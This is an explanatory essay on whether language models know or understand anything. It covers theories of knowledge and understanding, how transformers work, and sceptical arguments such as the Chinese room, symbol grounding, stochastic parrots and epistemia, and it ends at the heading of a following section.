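# Do language models know or understand anything? Their outputs, attributions and memory examined

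## What knowledge, understanding and a language model are

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models trained further to answer questions and carry out requests. They write fluently on almost any subject, and many people go to them for facts. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such systems know those facts or understand those subjects. The disagreement is partly about the machines and partly about what "know" and "understand" mean.

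If someone asks a chatbot what makes the tides rise and fall, it might reply that it is mainly the moon's gravity, link to a page on an oceanography site, and add that the moon pulls harder on the near side of the earth than on the far side. All of this is correct. If a person gave the same reply, most listeners would assume that she believed it, knew it, and understood something about tides.

Some of these assumptions can be true while others are false. An actor can speak a true line about the tides without believing it. Someone who guessed can believe the line without knowing it. Someone who heard from a friend that the moon causes tides can know it and still understand almost nothing about how. The linked page may also not support the answer, and the explanation may have little to do with how the answer was produced. It is usually safe to ignore these distinctions when people talk to each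 other, but not when they use a language model, so the words need definitions.

### Knowledge

Most of the philosophical literature concerns propositional knowledge, which is knowing that something is the case. The traditional analysis, as it appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), has three conditions. If S stands for a person and P for a proposition, S knows that P exactly when:

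1. the proposition is true;
2. S believes it;
3. S's belief in it is justified.

This is usually called "justified true belief". Its truth condition is the least problematic. For example, 84 is not prime, so nobody knows that it is, however sure they feel.

Belief here means outright belief. Someone who merely thinks that the home team will probably win has not settled the question, and so does not believe in this sense that the team will win. A few philosophers doubt that knowledge requires belief. In 1966 Colin Radford described Albert, who takes a quiz on English history and does not think he knows the answers. Asked when Queen Elizabeth died, he guesses 1603. He gets this and many of the other questions right because he once learned the dates and never forgot them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Some critics reply that Albert has a tacit belief, others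 that he is too unsure to know. So even a human being's run of right answers does not settle whether that person believes them.

Justification is whatever makes a true belief more than a lucky guess, such as evidence or a reliable way of forming the belief. Someone who feels certain for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does. A belief can be justified even if the believer has never argued for it, though the word "justification" can suggest otherwise. Most people know that five plus five equals ten, even though they have never defended the claim and would not know how to.

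Knowledge also seems to require holding a belief for the right reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ingrid, who ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous and then decides that it is dangerous because a black cat crosses the street. She has good reasons for her belief but does not hold it for those reasons. Philosophers call the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it "basing".

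In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), Gettier argued that the three conditions together are not enough for knowledge. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job, because the president of the company told him so. Smith has also counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but it is not knowledge, because the coins that make it true are ones he has never counted. Bertrand Russell had a shorter example of the same kind, in which someone reads the correct time off a stopped clock.

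Some repairs change the third condition. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if and only if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs, which wishful thinking, for example, does not. On the simplest reliabilist account of knowledge, S knows that P when P is true, S believes it, and a reliable cognitive process produced the belief. The believer need not be able to defend the belief. Fred Dretske considered this an advantage because it makes it easier to attribute knowledge to animals.

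Even a reliable process can produce a belief that is true only by luck. In a thought experiment, Henry is driving through a county where, unknown to him, nearly all the barns are just painted fronts. He happens to look at the one real barn and believes that it is a barn. His eyesight is reliable and his belief is true, but most people hesitate to say that he knows it is a barn, because he would have been wrong about almost any other barn he looked at.

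Virtue epistemology tries to tie the truth of a belief more closely to the person who holds it. Ernest Sosa, its best-known defender, compares a believer to an archer. A skilful shot can still hit the target by luck, as when one gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and a second blows it back. Sosa calls a shot "apt" when it succeeds through the archer's skill, and he takes knowledge to be apt belief, meaning belief that is true through the believer's intellectual ability. On this account Smith lacks knowledge, because his reasoning was competent but his belief was true by coincidence. Henry's case is harder. Sosa accepts that Henry knows there is a barn in front of him, and tries to explain away the contrary intuition. Other virtue epistemologists say that Henry lacks the ability to recognise barns in a place like that, or that he has it but luck explains his success.

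No analysis of knowledge has won general acceptance. Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that the search for one extra condition could not succeed. To build a counterexample, she starts with a belief that meets every condition except truth, then makes it true by luck. This method works against any added condition that does not itself guarantee truth. Timothy Williamson went further in 2000, arguing that knowledge is more basic than the components into which philosophers had tried to analyze it, and that they should stop trying.

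There are therefore no agreed criteria for deciding whether the chatbot knows about the tides. A reliabilist will ask how often answers produced in this way are true. Someone who thinks justification consists in having evidence will ask what evidence the system has. A follower of Sosa will ask whether the system is right because of an ability it has. All of them assume that there is a belief to assess, which is disputed for language models. Some epistemologists also recognise a weaker sense of "know" that doesn't require justification, and there are proposals to define knowledge for models with even fewer requirements.

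### Knowing how

People also know how to do things, such as play the piano, make a pie or speak a language. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that knowing how to do something amounts to knowing certain facts, which he called the "intellectualist legend". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes his alternative: knowing how and knowing facts are distinct kinds of knowledge, and a skilled performance need not display any knowledge of facts. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the intellectualist view in a 2001 paper, and Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, traces the contemporary debate to it.

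The dispute affects what a language model's skills show about its knowledge. A model can write a grammatical sentence or a working computer program, and it is natural to say that it "knows how". On Ryle's view, that could be true even if the model knew no facts. Stanley and Williamson hold that real know-how involves knowing facts, so if they are right, someone who denies that the model knows any facts would have to describe its skill in some other way.

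### Understanding

A student can memorise many facts from a textbook and understand very little, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* points out. Suppose she memorises that the moon is the main cause of tides, that most coasts have two high tides a day, and that the highest tides come around new moon and full moon. These facts are true and the textbook is a good one, so on most accounts she knows them. But if someone asks her what would happen to the tides if the moon were further away, or why a full moon matters, she can't answer unless she has memorised that too.

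She doesn't grasp how the items bear on one another. Jonathan Kvanvig, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), describes understanding as grasping "explanatory and conceptual connections between various pieces of information". Stephen Grimm thinks of the thing understood as a structure whose parts depend on one another. Grasping that structure means being able to anticipate how a change in one part will or won't change the others. For example, a car mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen.

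The student can give a reason without having this grip, since reasons can be memorised too. In Alison Hills's example, someone might accept, on another person's word, that it is right to give to charity because we owe assistance to the very needy, and have only a dim sense of how the two claims connect. For understanding, Hills requires what she calls cognitive control, which includes the ability to draw further inferences from the connection. Emily Sullivan disagrees that this sets understanding apart, observing that plain knowledge already takes abilities. For example, to know that a traffic light is red, one has to be able to get the colour right when it changes.

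Philosophers also disagree about how far knowing a cause takes a person towards understanding. Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* discusses a view, dating back at least to Aristotle, that someone who knows an eclipse occurred comes to understand why it occurred by learning its cause. Duncan Pritchard disagrees. He says that someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's pull causes the tides knows why they rise and fall, but will want to keep asking until she sees how the cause produces the effect.

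Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires true beliefs. Catherine Elgin holds that Copernicus advanced our understanding of the planets even though his central claim about circular orbits was false, whereas Kvanvig requires the beliefs that make up an understanding to be true. They also disagree about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that it is and that luck can undermine both. Kvanvig thinks that a reader who happens to pick the one accurate history of the Comanches off a shelf of bad ones can understand their dominance of the southern plains without knowing about it. For machines, Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, describe a further choice between locating understanding in a system's internal structure and in what the system can do.

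### How a language model works

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of many simple numerical units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number called a weight, and together the weights determine the network's output for a given input.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The model then computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. This is written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of the token in position i given all the tokens before it. After "The tides rise and fall because of the", a good model will give "moon" a high probability, "sun" a lower one and "banana" almost none. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. A reply of two hundred words takes a few hundred rounds.

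Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe what happens within a round. The model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. The initial list for "cat" is the same in every sentence. The lists then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's list with information from that token and earlier ones, giving more weight to those that matter most in context. A small network then transforms the result. For example, attention enables the model to connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy" (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). By the last layer, the final token's list reflects the text before it, and the model uses that list to compute the probabilities for the next token. This design, called the transformer, is the dominant one for language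 models.

Training sets the weights. During pretraining, the developers run the network on text and code from websites, books and other sources, often trillions of words. At each point the network computes probabilities for the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. For example, the network gradually comes to assign a high probability to "way" after the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina* up to "unhappy in its own". The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into a chatbot. Typically the developers train it further on examples of good replies, then adjust it again to make it more likely to produce the kind of reply that human raters, or other AI systems, have ranked highly.

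This description of training doesn't settle whether a language model knows anything. Goldstein and Levinstein note that pretraining rewards a model for predicting text well and doesn't directly reward it for representing the world or truth, which is a real reason for doubt. But Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that because a model was pretrained to predict tokens, it only predicts tokens and therefore cannot reason. The inference leaves out post-training and treats the task that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does. Predicting text about tides might or might not require an internal model of tides, and researchers have to examine the trained network to find out.

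### Where the information sits

Information that reaches the user in a chatbot's answer can sit in four different places.

A language model's weights store the results of its training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next unless someone retrains or edits the model. For example, texts about tides often mention the moon, so training adjusted the weights to make "moon" more likely in such texts. Those adjustments remain in the weights as numbers, not as sentences about tides that someone could look up.

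Activations are the temporary values that the network computes while it processes a particular input, including the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. When Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models represent the world, they are asking about activations, which they distinguish from "the more permanent weights".

The context is the text the model can use at a given moment: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents a search tool has fetched. If the user wrote three messages ago that she lives by the sea, that fact is in the context and can affect the answer without changing the model's weights.

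External memory consists of notes, files and databases outside the model. Their contents affect the answer only when software copies them into the context. If a chatbot greets a user by name after a month, the software probably saved the name in a note during the earlier conversation and inserted the note into the new one. The chatbot usually has not learned the name in the way it learned about the moon.

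The chatbot could have drawn on different combinations of these places for its answer about the tides. It may have run a search and had the page it linked to in its context when it wrote the reply, or it may have produced both the answer and the web address from its weights without opening a page. The user may see the same words either way. Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained system, whose weights are frozen, from what they call an embedded system, which is a trained system with access to resources such as the internet or a person's instructions. They compare the difference to that between the graduates of a school and the same graduates with pencil and paper. Whether the chatbot understands tides can depend on whether we mean the network alone or the network with a search engine.

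Output here means the text that the system returns to the user. It excludes the activations and probabilities behind that text, and quite different computations can produce the same output. An attribution is a claim about where something comes from or who holds it. The chatbot's link is an attribution, and so is any reason it states for its answer. The user's later remark that the chatbot "believes" the moon causes the tides is also an attribution.

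Memory is the loosest of these words, since people use it for the traces of training in the weights, for the earlier part of a conversation, and for saved files. On its own, it means only that earlier information is available for later use, so a claim about a model's memory is clear only if it specifies where the information is stored. For example, information about the moon's role in the tides may be stored in the weights, and the user's name in a file that she can delete.

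## The argument that models produce language without understanding it

A language model can explain the tides in clear and accurate English. Sceptics hold that it does so without understanding either English or the tides. Some of them point to the mistakes that models make, but their strongest case doesn't depend on mistakes. It allows that every answer might be right:

1. To understand a language, one has to connect its words with the things they are about, or with what speakers mean by them.
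2. A language model learns only from text, by predicting which words come next.
3. Text alone does not supply that connection, however much of it there is.
4. So a language model does not understand the language it produces.

This conflicts with the impression people get from talking to these systems. Sceptics explain this by saying that people take fluent language as a sign of a mind whether or not there is one, so the impression is poor evidence of understanding. The argument developed over about forty years, starting with a thought experiment about computers in general.

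### The Chinese room

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle asked readers to imagine him locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in slips of paper with characters on them. He finds the matching shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes, and passes those back. The slips he receives are questions, and the rules are so good that his replies read like a native speaker's, even though he understands neither the questions nor the replies.

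Like Searle in the room, a computer running such a program identifies symbols by their shape and follows rules for combining them. So, he argued, the computer doesn't understand Chinese either. He summed this up by saying that syntax (the rules for arranging symbols) is not sufficient for semantics (what the symbols are about). He was attacking the idea that running the right program is enough for understanding. He thought a machine could understand, since he considered the brain a machine.

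The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system that also contains the rulebook and the slips, and that the whole system understands Chinese even if he does not. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do every step in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese.

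Searle's answer is weaker than it looks. He couldn't say in English what the last question was about, but he would produce a sensible reply if asked in Chinese. His failure in English shows that he cannot translate, but it doesn't quite show that nothing in him understands Chinese. It is also hard to know how much to trust an intuition about a person doing a computer's work. To produce a single token of even a small language model by hand, Searle would need to do roughly a billion multiplications, which would take more than thirty years at one a second.

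William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has argued since the 1980s that syntax can suffice for semantics, even though meaning seems to require a relation between symbols and things outside the system. People also connect words to things through internal states. Seeing a cat sets off activity in a person's brain, and she links the word "cat" to that activity. If a system has internal stand-ins for objects as well as for words, the links between them are also inside the system, and a program can operate on those links as it does on any other symbols.

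Someone can accept this and still doubt that language models understand. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, sees no scientific reason why a computer could not be intelligent, but he finds that current models lack much of what intelligence needs, including plans of their own, a concern for truth, and an organised model of the world. He admits that the models improve almost daily and that parts of his list may already be out of date. So he disagrees with Searle about what computers could ever do, but largely agrees with the sceptics about current models.

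Searle's defenders will say that internal stand-ins are only more symbols, and that nothing has yet made any of them stand for a cat.

### Symbol grounding

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned that complaint into a question in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Goldstein and Levinstein explain it as the problem of how the interpretation of symbols can be intrinsic to a system and not just dependent on the meanings in our heads. For example, a printed tide table is about the sea only because people read it that way.

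Harnad went further than Searle by saying what was missing and how a designer might supply it. He proposed that a system's most basic words should rest on an ability to recognise the things they name through its senses. It could then define other words using these. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a sentence that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and will then recognise a zebra on seeing one.

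Searle's and Harnad's arguments treat robots differently. Searle argued that giving a computer a camera and mechanical arms would not make it understand, because the camera would only feed more symbols into the room. Harnad thought the right kind of sensory connection would solve the problem. His argument applies only to systems without one, and a network trained only on text is one of the clearest examples.

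### The octopus

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller distinguished a language's form, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they defined as the relation between the form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. They argued that a system trained only on form, such as a language model trained only on text, has no way to learn meaning.

They illustrated this with a story. Two people live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how each person will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and answers one of them in the other's place. It manages small talk well. But when the islander invents a catapult, describes how to build it and asks what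 her friend thinks, the octopus cannot work out what would happen if someone built one, because it has never come across a catapult or anything else on land. Later, a bear chases her and she asks how she might defend herself with some sticks, but the octopus cannot give her any useful advice.

In Searle's Chinese room, the answers are perfect, and the dispute is about what goes on inside. Bender and Koller's octopus, by contrast, is supposed to give answers that reveal its lack of understanding. They expected a system trained only on form to fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", a prediction that can be checked against how such systems perform.

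The octopus argument predicts that language models will fail at practical problems about unfamiliar arrangements of objects, but models have solved some of these. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, Keyon Vafa, a researcher at the Harvard Data Science Initiative, gives the example of asking a model in what order to stack a marble, an inflatable beach ball, a stove pot and some grass so that the marble balances on top. The model answers correctly, though the question was presumably not in its training data. A sceptic can reply that the training text contains plenty about balls and pots, or that the test was not sensitive enough. But if she says this about every test that a model passes, she has given up the prediction and returned to Searle's position that no answer could count as evidence of understanding.

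Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about what the octopus can represent. They grant that it carries information about the catapult, because it can predict who will say what about the device. They also suggest, though the story leaves this out, that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists infer the existence of things too small to see from patterns they can see. They say there is little direct evidence that language models do this. The best evidence they cite is a 2024 experiment in which Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences generated by a hidden process. The arrangement of the models' activations matched what theory predicts for an ideal observer who keeps track of the hidden process from its outputs. The setting was artificial, but the result shows that a network can learn the structure of something it never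 observes directly.

### How words learned from text could be about things

The claim that text cannot connect words to the world depends on what that connection is, and philosophers of language disagree about that. On some theories, a model trained on text may already have the connection.

Some theories explain what a word refers to by its history. In the 1970s Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to someone because a chain of uses leads back to an original naming. So a speaker who knows only that Richard Feynman was a physicist still refers to him when she uses his name, even if she is wrong about nearly everything else she believes about him. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), whose argument Millière and Buckner describe, apply this to language models. If speakers can refer despite ignorance and error, a model's words may refer too, as long as the model counts as part of a community whose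 words have the right history. People who met Feynman wrote about him, others wrote about what they had read, and the model learned the name from these texts.

The main difficulty is that Kripke required a speaker to intend to use a name for the same person as those she learned it from did, and a model may have no intentions. Koch (2025) thinks a model's design can replace this intention, because its developers built it to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp (2025) drops the requirement, pointing out that people sometimes pass a name on mechanically. Neither answer obviously covers new names. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) observe that models seem able to name things they have just made, such as the parts of a picture made from typed characters, and no earlier user fixed what those names refer to.

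If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model's sentence about Feynman does refer to Feynman, and the sceptic is wrong to call it meaningless. But a speaker can refer to something while understanding little about it. Hilary Putnam, who defended a similar theory, admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because other people could tell them apart. A model could be in the same position with every tree and every physicist. Since the theory requires very little of a speaker for reference, showing that a model refers to things does not show that it understands much about them.

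Piantadosi and Hill (2022) start from a different theory, in which a concept gets its meaning from its role in a network of other concepts. They note that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are both meaningful, though nobody can point to justice and no perpetual motion machine exists. Understanding the second term involves knowing that such a machine would run for ever without fuel and that physics rules it out. People's writing reflects how the concepts they hold connect, so a model could learn those connections from text. Learning them would come closer to understanding in the sense of grasping how the parts of a subject depend on one another.

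The theory also raises harder problems. Millière and Buckner point out that if a concept's meaning depends on the whole network, a change anywhere could change every meaning in it. It is also hard to see how connections among concepts could by themselves determine what would make a sentence true. The theory also requires those connections to be inferential, whereas a model learns which words tend to occur together. It is unclear whether that gives the model the inference from "this machine needs no fuel and never stops" to "this machine is impossible" or only a tendency to write one after the other. Ned Block, who developed the theory, also counted links to perception and action as part of a concept's role, and a text-only model lacks those links.

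Mollo and Millière (2025) take up Harnad's question. They call their version the vector grounding problem, because a language model works with vectors, or lists of numbers, where Harnad's machines worked with symbols. Their answer draws on theories that explain representation by function. On these theories, an internal state is about the world if a selection process has favoured it because it carries information about the world. They think that pretraining may not do this, since it rewards only good predictions about text. But in post-training, developers adjust the model to give answers that people rate highly, and people prefer factually accurate answers. Post-training therefore preserves some internal states because they help the model get facts right.

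The weak point in this argument is its reliance on raters, who reward answers that seem accurate to them, whether or not they are. If post-training selects for plausibility to raters, it gives the model's internal states the function that sceptics always said they had, which is to produce plausible text. How closely plausibility to raters matches accuracy depends on how well the raters check. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think the argument depends on post-training. They say that some internal grasp of physics helps a model predict the next word in a physics textbook, so training on prediction could itself select for tracking the world.

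### Stochastic parrots

The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, much of which is about other subjects, such as the environmental harm from training large models and the prejudices in the text they learn from. They added two points to the octopus argument. First, they described models as stitching together sequences of words from their training data, without understanding, according to how likely the words are to go together ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Second, they attributed the apparent understanding to the reader, who finds coherent meaning in the text because people habitually read language as the work of someone who meant something by it.

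"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also explains why models lack what a human speaker has. Rapaport quotes its claim that a model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, and that it couldn't be, since "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener". He points out that if this is the reason for the deficit, different training might remove it. Training has changed since 2021, and developers now routinely train models on conversations and on people's reactions to replies. Whether that counts as sharing thoughts with a listener is debatable, but models are no longer trained only on finished text.

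In everyday arguments, the parrot comparison has become the remark that a language model "only predicts the next word". Millière and Buckner's redescription fallacy is the mistake of treating that remark as a full account of what a trained model does. Rapaport makes the same point about himself. If asked what he is doing, he could truthfully answer that he is firing neurons, but he is also writing an essay by firing them. Similarly, "it predicts the next word" is true of a model that recites tide times from memory, and would also be true of one that works them out.

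Goldstein and Levinstein add that the parrot argument may prove too much, because humans also learn a great deal by picking up statistical patterns, and nobody concludes that humans understand nothing. The important question is what a system becomes able to do by learning.

These replies remove a bad reason for thinking that models don't understand, but they give no reason to think that they do. A careful sceptic can drop the slogan and instead make claims about trained models that experiments can test. Titus (2024), for instance, argues that sensitivity to statistical properties explains their behaviour better than sensitivity to meaning does. Others say that models succeed mainly on problems close to ones in their training text and fail when the wording or structure of a familiar task changes. Hardly anyone now thinks that a model just looks up stored conversations, since models write sentences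 that are not in their training data.

### Why readers are easily persuaded

Much evidence supports the sceptics' explanation of why models seem to understand, and most of it is older than the models. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published Eliza, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what the user typed and returning stock phrases. Some users reacted to it as if it were a real therapist, a tendency still called the Eliza effect. Rapaport describes a conversation in which the user played Hamlet. Near the end, Eliza happened to repeat one of the user's earlier remarks at a point where it gave the user a good new idea about the play. The user replied, "How interesting! I never thought of that!", although the idea was the user's own.

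People attribute motives even to things that don't use language. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a short film of two triangles and a circle moving about, and viewers can hardly help seeing the shapes as characters with motives.

Putnam gave a similar example, in which an ant crawling across sand happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill. Most people would say that the ant has not drawn Churchill. They find it harder not to assume understanding when they see a sentence. Cheryl Chen, a philosopher at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that we assume anyone who says "It's raining" knows about weather and has felt rain on her skin. This assumption is nearly always correct between human beings, so listeners have little practice in questioning it.

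Much of the trouble arises because fluent mistakes look the same as fluent true statements. Rapaport once searched for the actor David Alan Grier. According to Google's automatic summary, the actor also taught technology policy at George Washington University. Rapaport was impressed until he learned that two men had that name.

The ant comparison has limits. The ant's line resembles Churchill by coincidence, whereas a language model's sentences about Churchill depend on what people have written about him. If he had lived a different life, those sentences would be different.

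### Epistemia

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, and several colleagues have named the reader's mistake "epistemia" and tried to study it experimentally. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the illusion of knowledge that arises when surface plausibility replaces verification.

The researchers tested whether models could judge the reliability of news sites. They collected the homepage text of 7,715 English-language sites and gave it to six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, without examples or a definition of reliability. Each model had to call each site reliable or unreliable, state the site's political leaning and list keywords to explain the verdict. After the researchers removed inactive sites and badly formatted replies, 2,286 sites remained. They compared the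 models' verdicts with those of NewsGuard, an organisation whose staff rate news sites against written standards such as transparency about ownership and willingness to correct errors.

The models' classifications matched NewsGuard's for 85 to 97 per cent of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable sites. GPT-4o mini classified 32 per cent of these as unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35 per cent. The researchers also compared the models' classifications with a second organisation's ratings, from Media Bias/Fact Check, for 916 of the sites. On this comparison, the models were often more than 90 per cent accurate for sites with high or low credibility, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick classified about three quarters of the medium-credibility sites as unreliable.

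Two other results give evidence about how the models rated the sites. Among sites that NewsGuard rated reliable, the models wrongly rated right-leaning ones unreliable more often than others. The researchers think this is probably because extreme political language and misinformation often appear together in the training text, so a reliable site that uses some of the same vocabulary gets a poor rating. When given only a site's web address, the models did almost as well as they did with its homepage. On a measure for which 1 is perfect, Gemini scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage, and GPT scored 0.77 and 0.79.

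The political result is the better evidence for the sceptics, because it suggests that the models relied on which words tend to appear together and not on editorial standards. The result with web addresses is harder to interpret. It shows that GPT, at least, gained little from reading the homepage. But a person who saw only the name of a well-known newspaper would also judge it by reputation, and we would still say that she had beliefs about it. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones.

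The researchers then had people and models follow the same procedure: choosing criteria from a fixed list, retrieving pages and justifying their ratings. The two groups prioritized different criteria. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi describes an experiment with 50 people and six models. He writes that people justified their ratings with outside facts, earlier events and their own experience, while the models' justifications reflected patterns in language even when the ratings agreed.

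He concludes that a language model "cannot represent truth in the first place", and cannot form beliefs, revise them or check them against the world. The experiments don't come near to establishing this. They compared ratings and justifications, both of which are output, and did not examine any model's activations. A model's justification is also poor evidence of how it reached its answer, so it cannot show that the model merely associated words. Loru and colleagues were more careful, and wrote only that models "may rely on lexical associations and statistical priors".

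The stronger conclusion really depends on an argument about how models work, which Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, set out in detail. They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph whose points are tokens. Each step is a random draw from the model's probabilities given the context so far, cₜ:

wₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | cₜ)

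They argue that nothing in this procedure refers to truth. The system draws true and false continuations from the same distribution, so a false answer is not a malfunction, and a true one occurs only when likely wording happens to match the facts. More data and larger networks make the probabilities more exact, but these are still probabilities of wording. They also compare human and machine judgment in seven stages and find a "fault line" at each: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking) and value.

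A language model's probabilities for the next token depend on the whole context. After "the moon", different words will be likely in a text about tides and in one about werewolves. If the probabilities depended only on the current token, each step in a walk on a graph would have a fixed probability, and there would be little room for anything like a belief. The equation includes the context as cₜ, but neither it nor the picture of a walk on a graph describes how the network gets from cₜ to the probabilities. If a model has any internal picture of the world, it will be in that computation. So the claim that a model has no internal way of telling true from false is a claim about its activations, and the fact that software draws tokens at random cannot settle it.

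Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, make a similar objection as part of a broader complaint. They accept the warning about fluent answers but think it rests on an unfair comparison. It compares a person who has a body, a history, colleagues, instruments and institutions that catch her mistakes with a bare network, without the search tools, users and organisations that surround it in practice. People on their own also confuse correlation with cause and misjudge how sure they should be, and much of their reliability comes from records, replication and criticism by others. So part of the gap that Quattrociocchi and his co-authors find comes from how they set up the comparison.

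Cabitza and Colombo do not claim that the models understand, though. They think a language model automates one phase of writing, much as a telescope does part of an astronomer's work without perceiving anything. In their view, understanding belongs to the wider practice in which people interpret, check and take responsibility for the model's output. Their criticism shows that a system without understanding can still contribute to someone's knowledge, but it does not refute the sceptics' main conclusion.

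### Systems that see and act

Quattrociocchi compares a language model to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never encountered a body. That comparison would have been fair for nearly all language models in 2020, but many current systems also take in images and sound, use search engines and other programs, and act on the results.

This matters most for Harnad's argument. Goldstein and Levinstein describe models that process both pictures and words, and represent a photograph of a cat and the word "cat" in the same space of internal vectors. If such a model can pick out a zebra in a photograph and connect it with the word, it has much of what Harnad asked for, at least for visible things. They conclude that even a successful grounding argument would be a Pyrrhic victory, because it would apply only to models that don't process pictures, and those that do have essentially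 the same architecture.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues disagree. They say that a model's access to images remains derivative, because the model receives vectors from a pretrained component and does not explore its surroundings with a body. The first reason isn't very persuasive, since the human brain also receives signals that the eye has already processed. The second is better, because an infant learns what a cup is partly by turning it over and dropping it, and labelled photographs are a poor substitute for handling it.

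They also think search and other tools make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing". The grounding argument supports them on search, because a web page is only more text. But some tools return results that don't depend on what anyone has written. When a coding agent, which is a language model that can edit and run programs, runs a program that crashes, it receives an error message. The message is text, but the crash caused it, and the agent can then revise the code and run it again. Google's PaLM-E connected a language model to a robot, and when someone asked for a bag of potato chips from the counter, the robot could find the bag among other objects and pick it up. It is hard to maintain that nothing in such systems depends on the state of the world.

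Some sceptics' arguments do not depend on the premise about text. Searle would treat the camera image and the error message as more symbols to be manipulated by rule. Bender and Koller's requirement of communicative intent also still stands, because a webcam does not supply an intention to communicate. Mollo and Millière, who are not sceptics, agree that perception and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to represent the world. On their view, training must have selected the model's internal states for that purpose, so a camera helps only if training used it in the right way.

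### Unproven and absent

Sceptics often fail to distinguish the claim that fluency does not establish understanding from the stronger claim that language models have no understanding. The evidence about readers strongly supports the first claim, and would do so even if models understood a great deal. Eliza's users misjudged it because they relied on fluency, an unreliable sign of understanding, but people who rely on an unreliable sign can still be right.

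To reach the ambitious conclusion, a sceptic has to name something that understanding requires and show that models lack it. The candidates include sensory contact with things, communicative intent, internal states with the right function, and consciousness. For each candidate, some philosophers deny that understanding requires it or think that some models have it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' position is unusually hard to test. They write, in a passage that Cabitza and Colombo quote, that epistemia "persists even when outputs are accurate, calibrated, or behaviorally aligned". If so, no improvement in a model's answers could count against their position, which depends entirely on their argument about the architecture.

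Better evidence that a model lacks understanding comes from studies that test a particular model for a particular kind of understanding. Vafa and his colleagues trained a model on street directions in Manhattan, and it gave accurate routes 99 per cent of the time. But when they reconstructed the map that its answers implied, they found invented roads, jumps across Central Park and diagonals through the grid. Vafa concluded that the model had no coherent conception of Manhattan, though a passenger following its directions would almost never have noticed. The result applies to one model trained only on directions, and Vafa also reports the correct answer about the marble and the beach ball. He thinks the world models of current language models are lacking, and that measuring them is a way to improve them.

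In 1950, Turing compared his test for machines to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". An examiner who suspects that a fluent answer is parroted asks a further question before judging the student, such as what would happen to the tides if the moon were further away.

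## The argument that models have beliefs about the world

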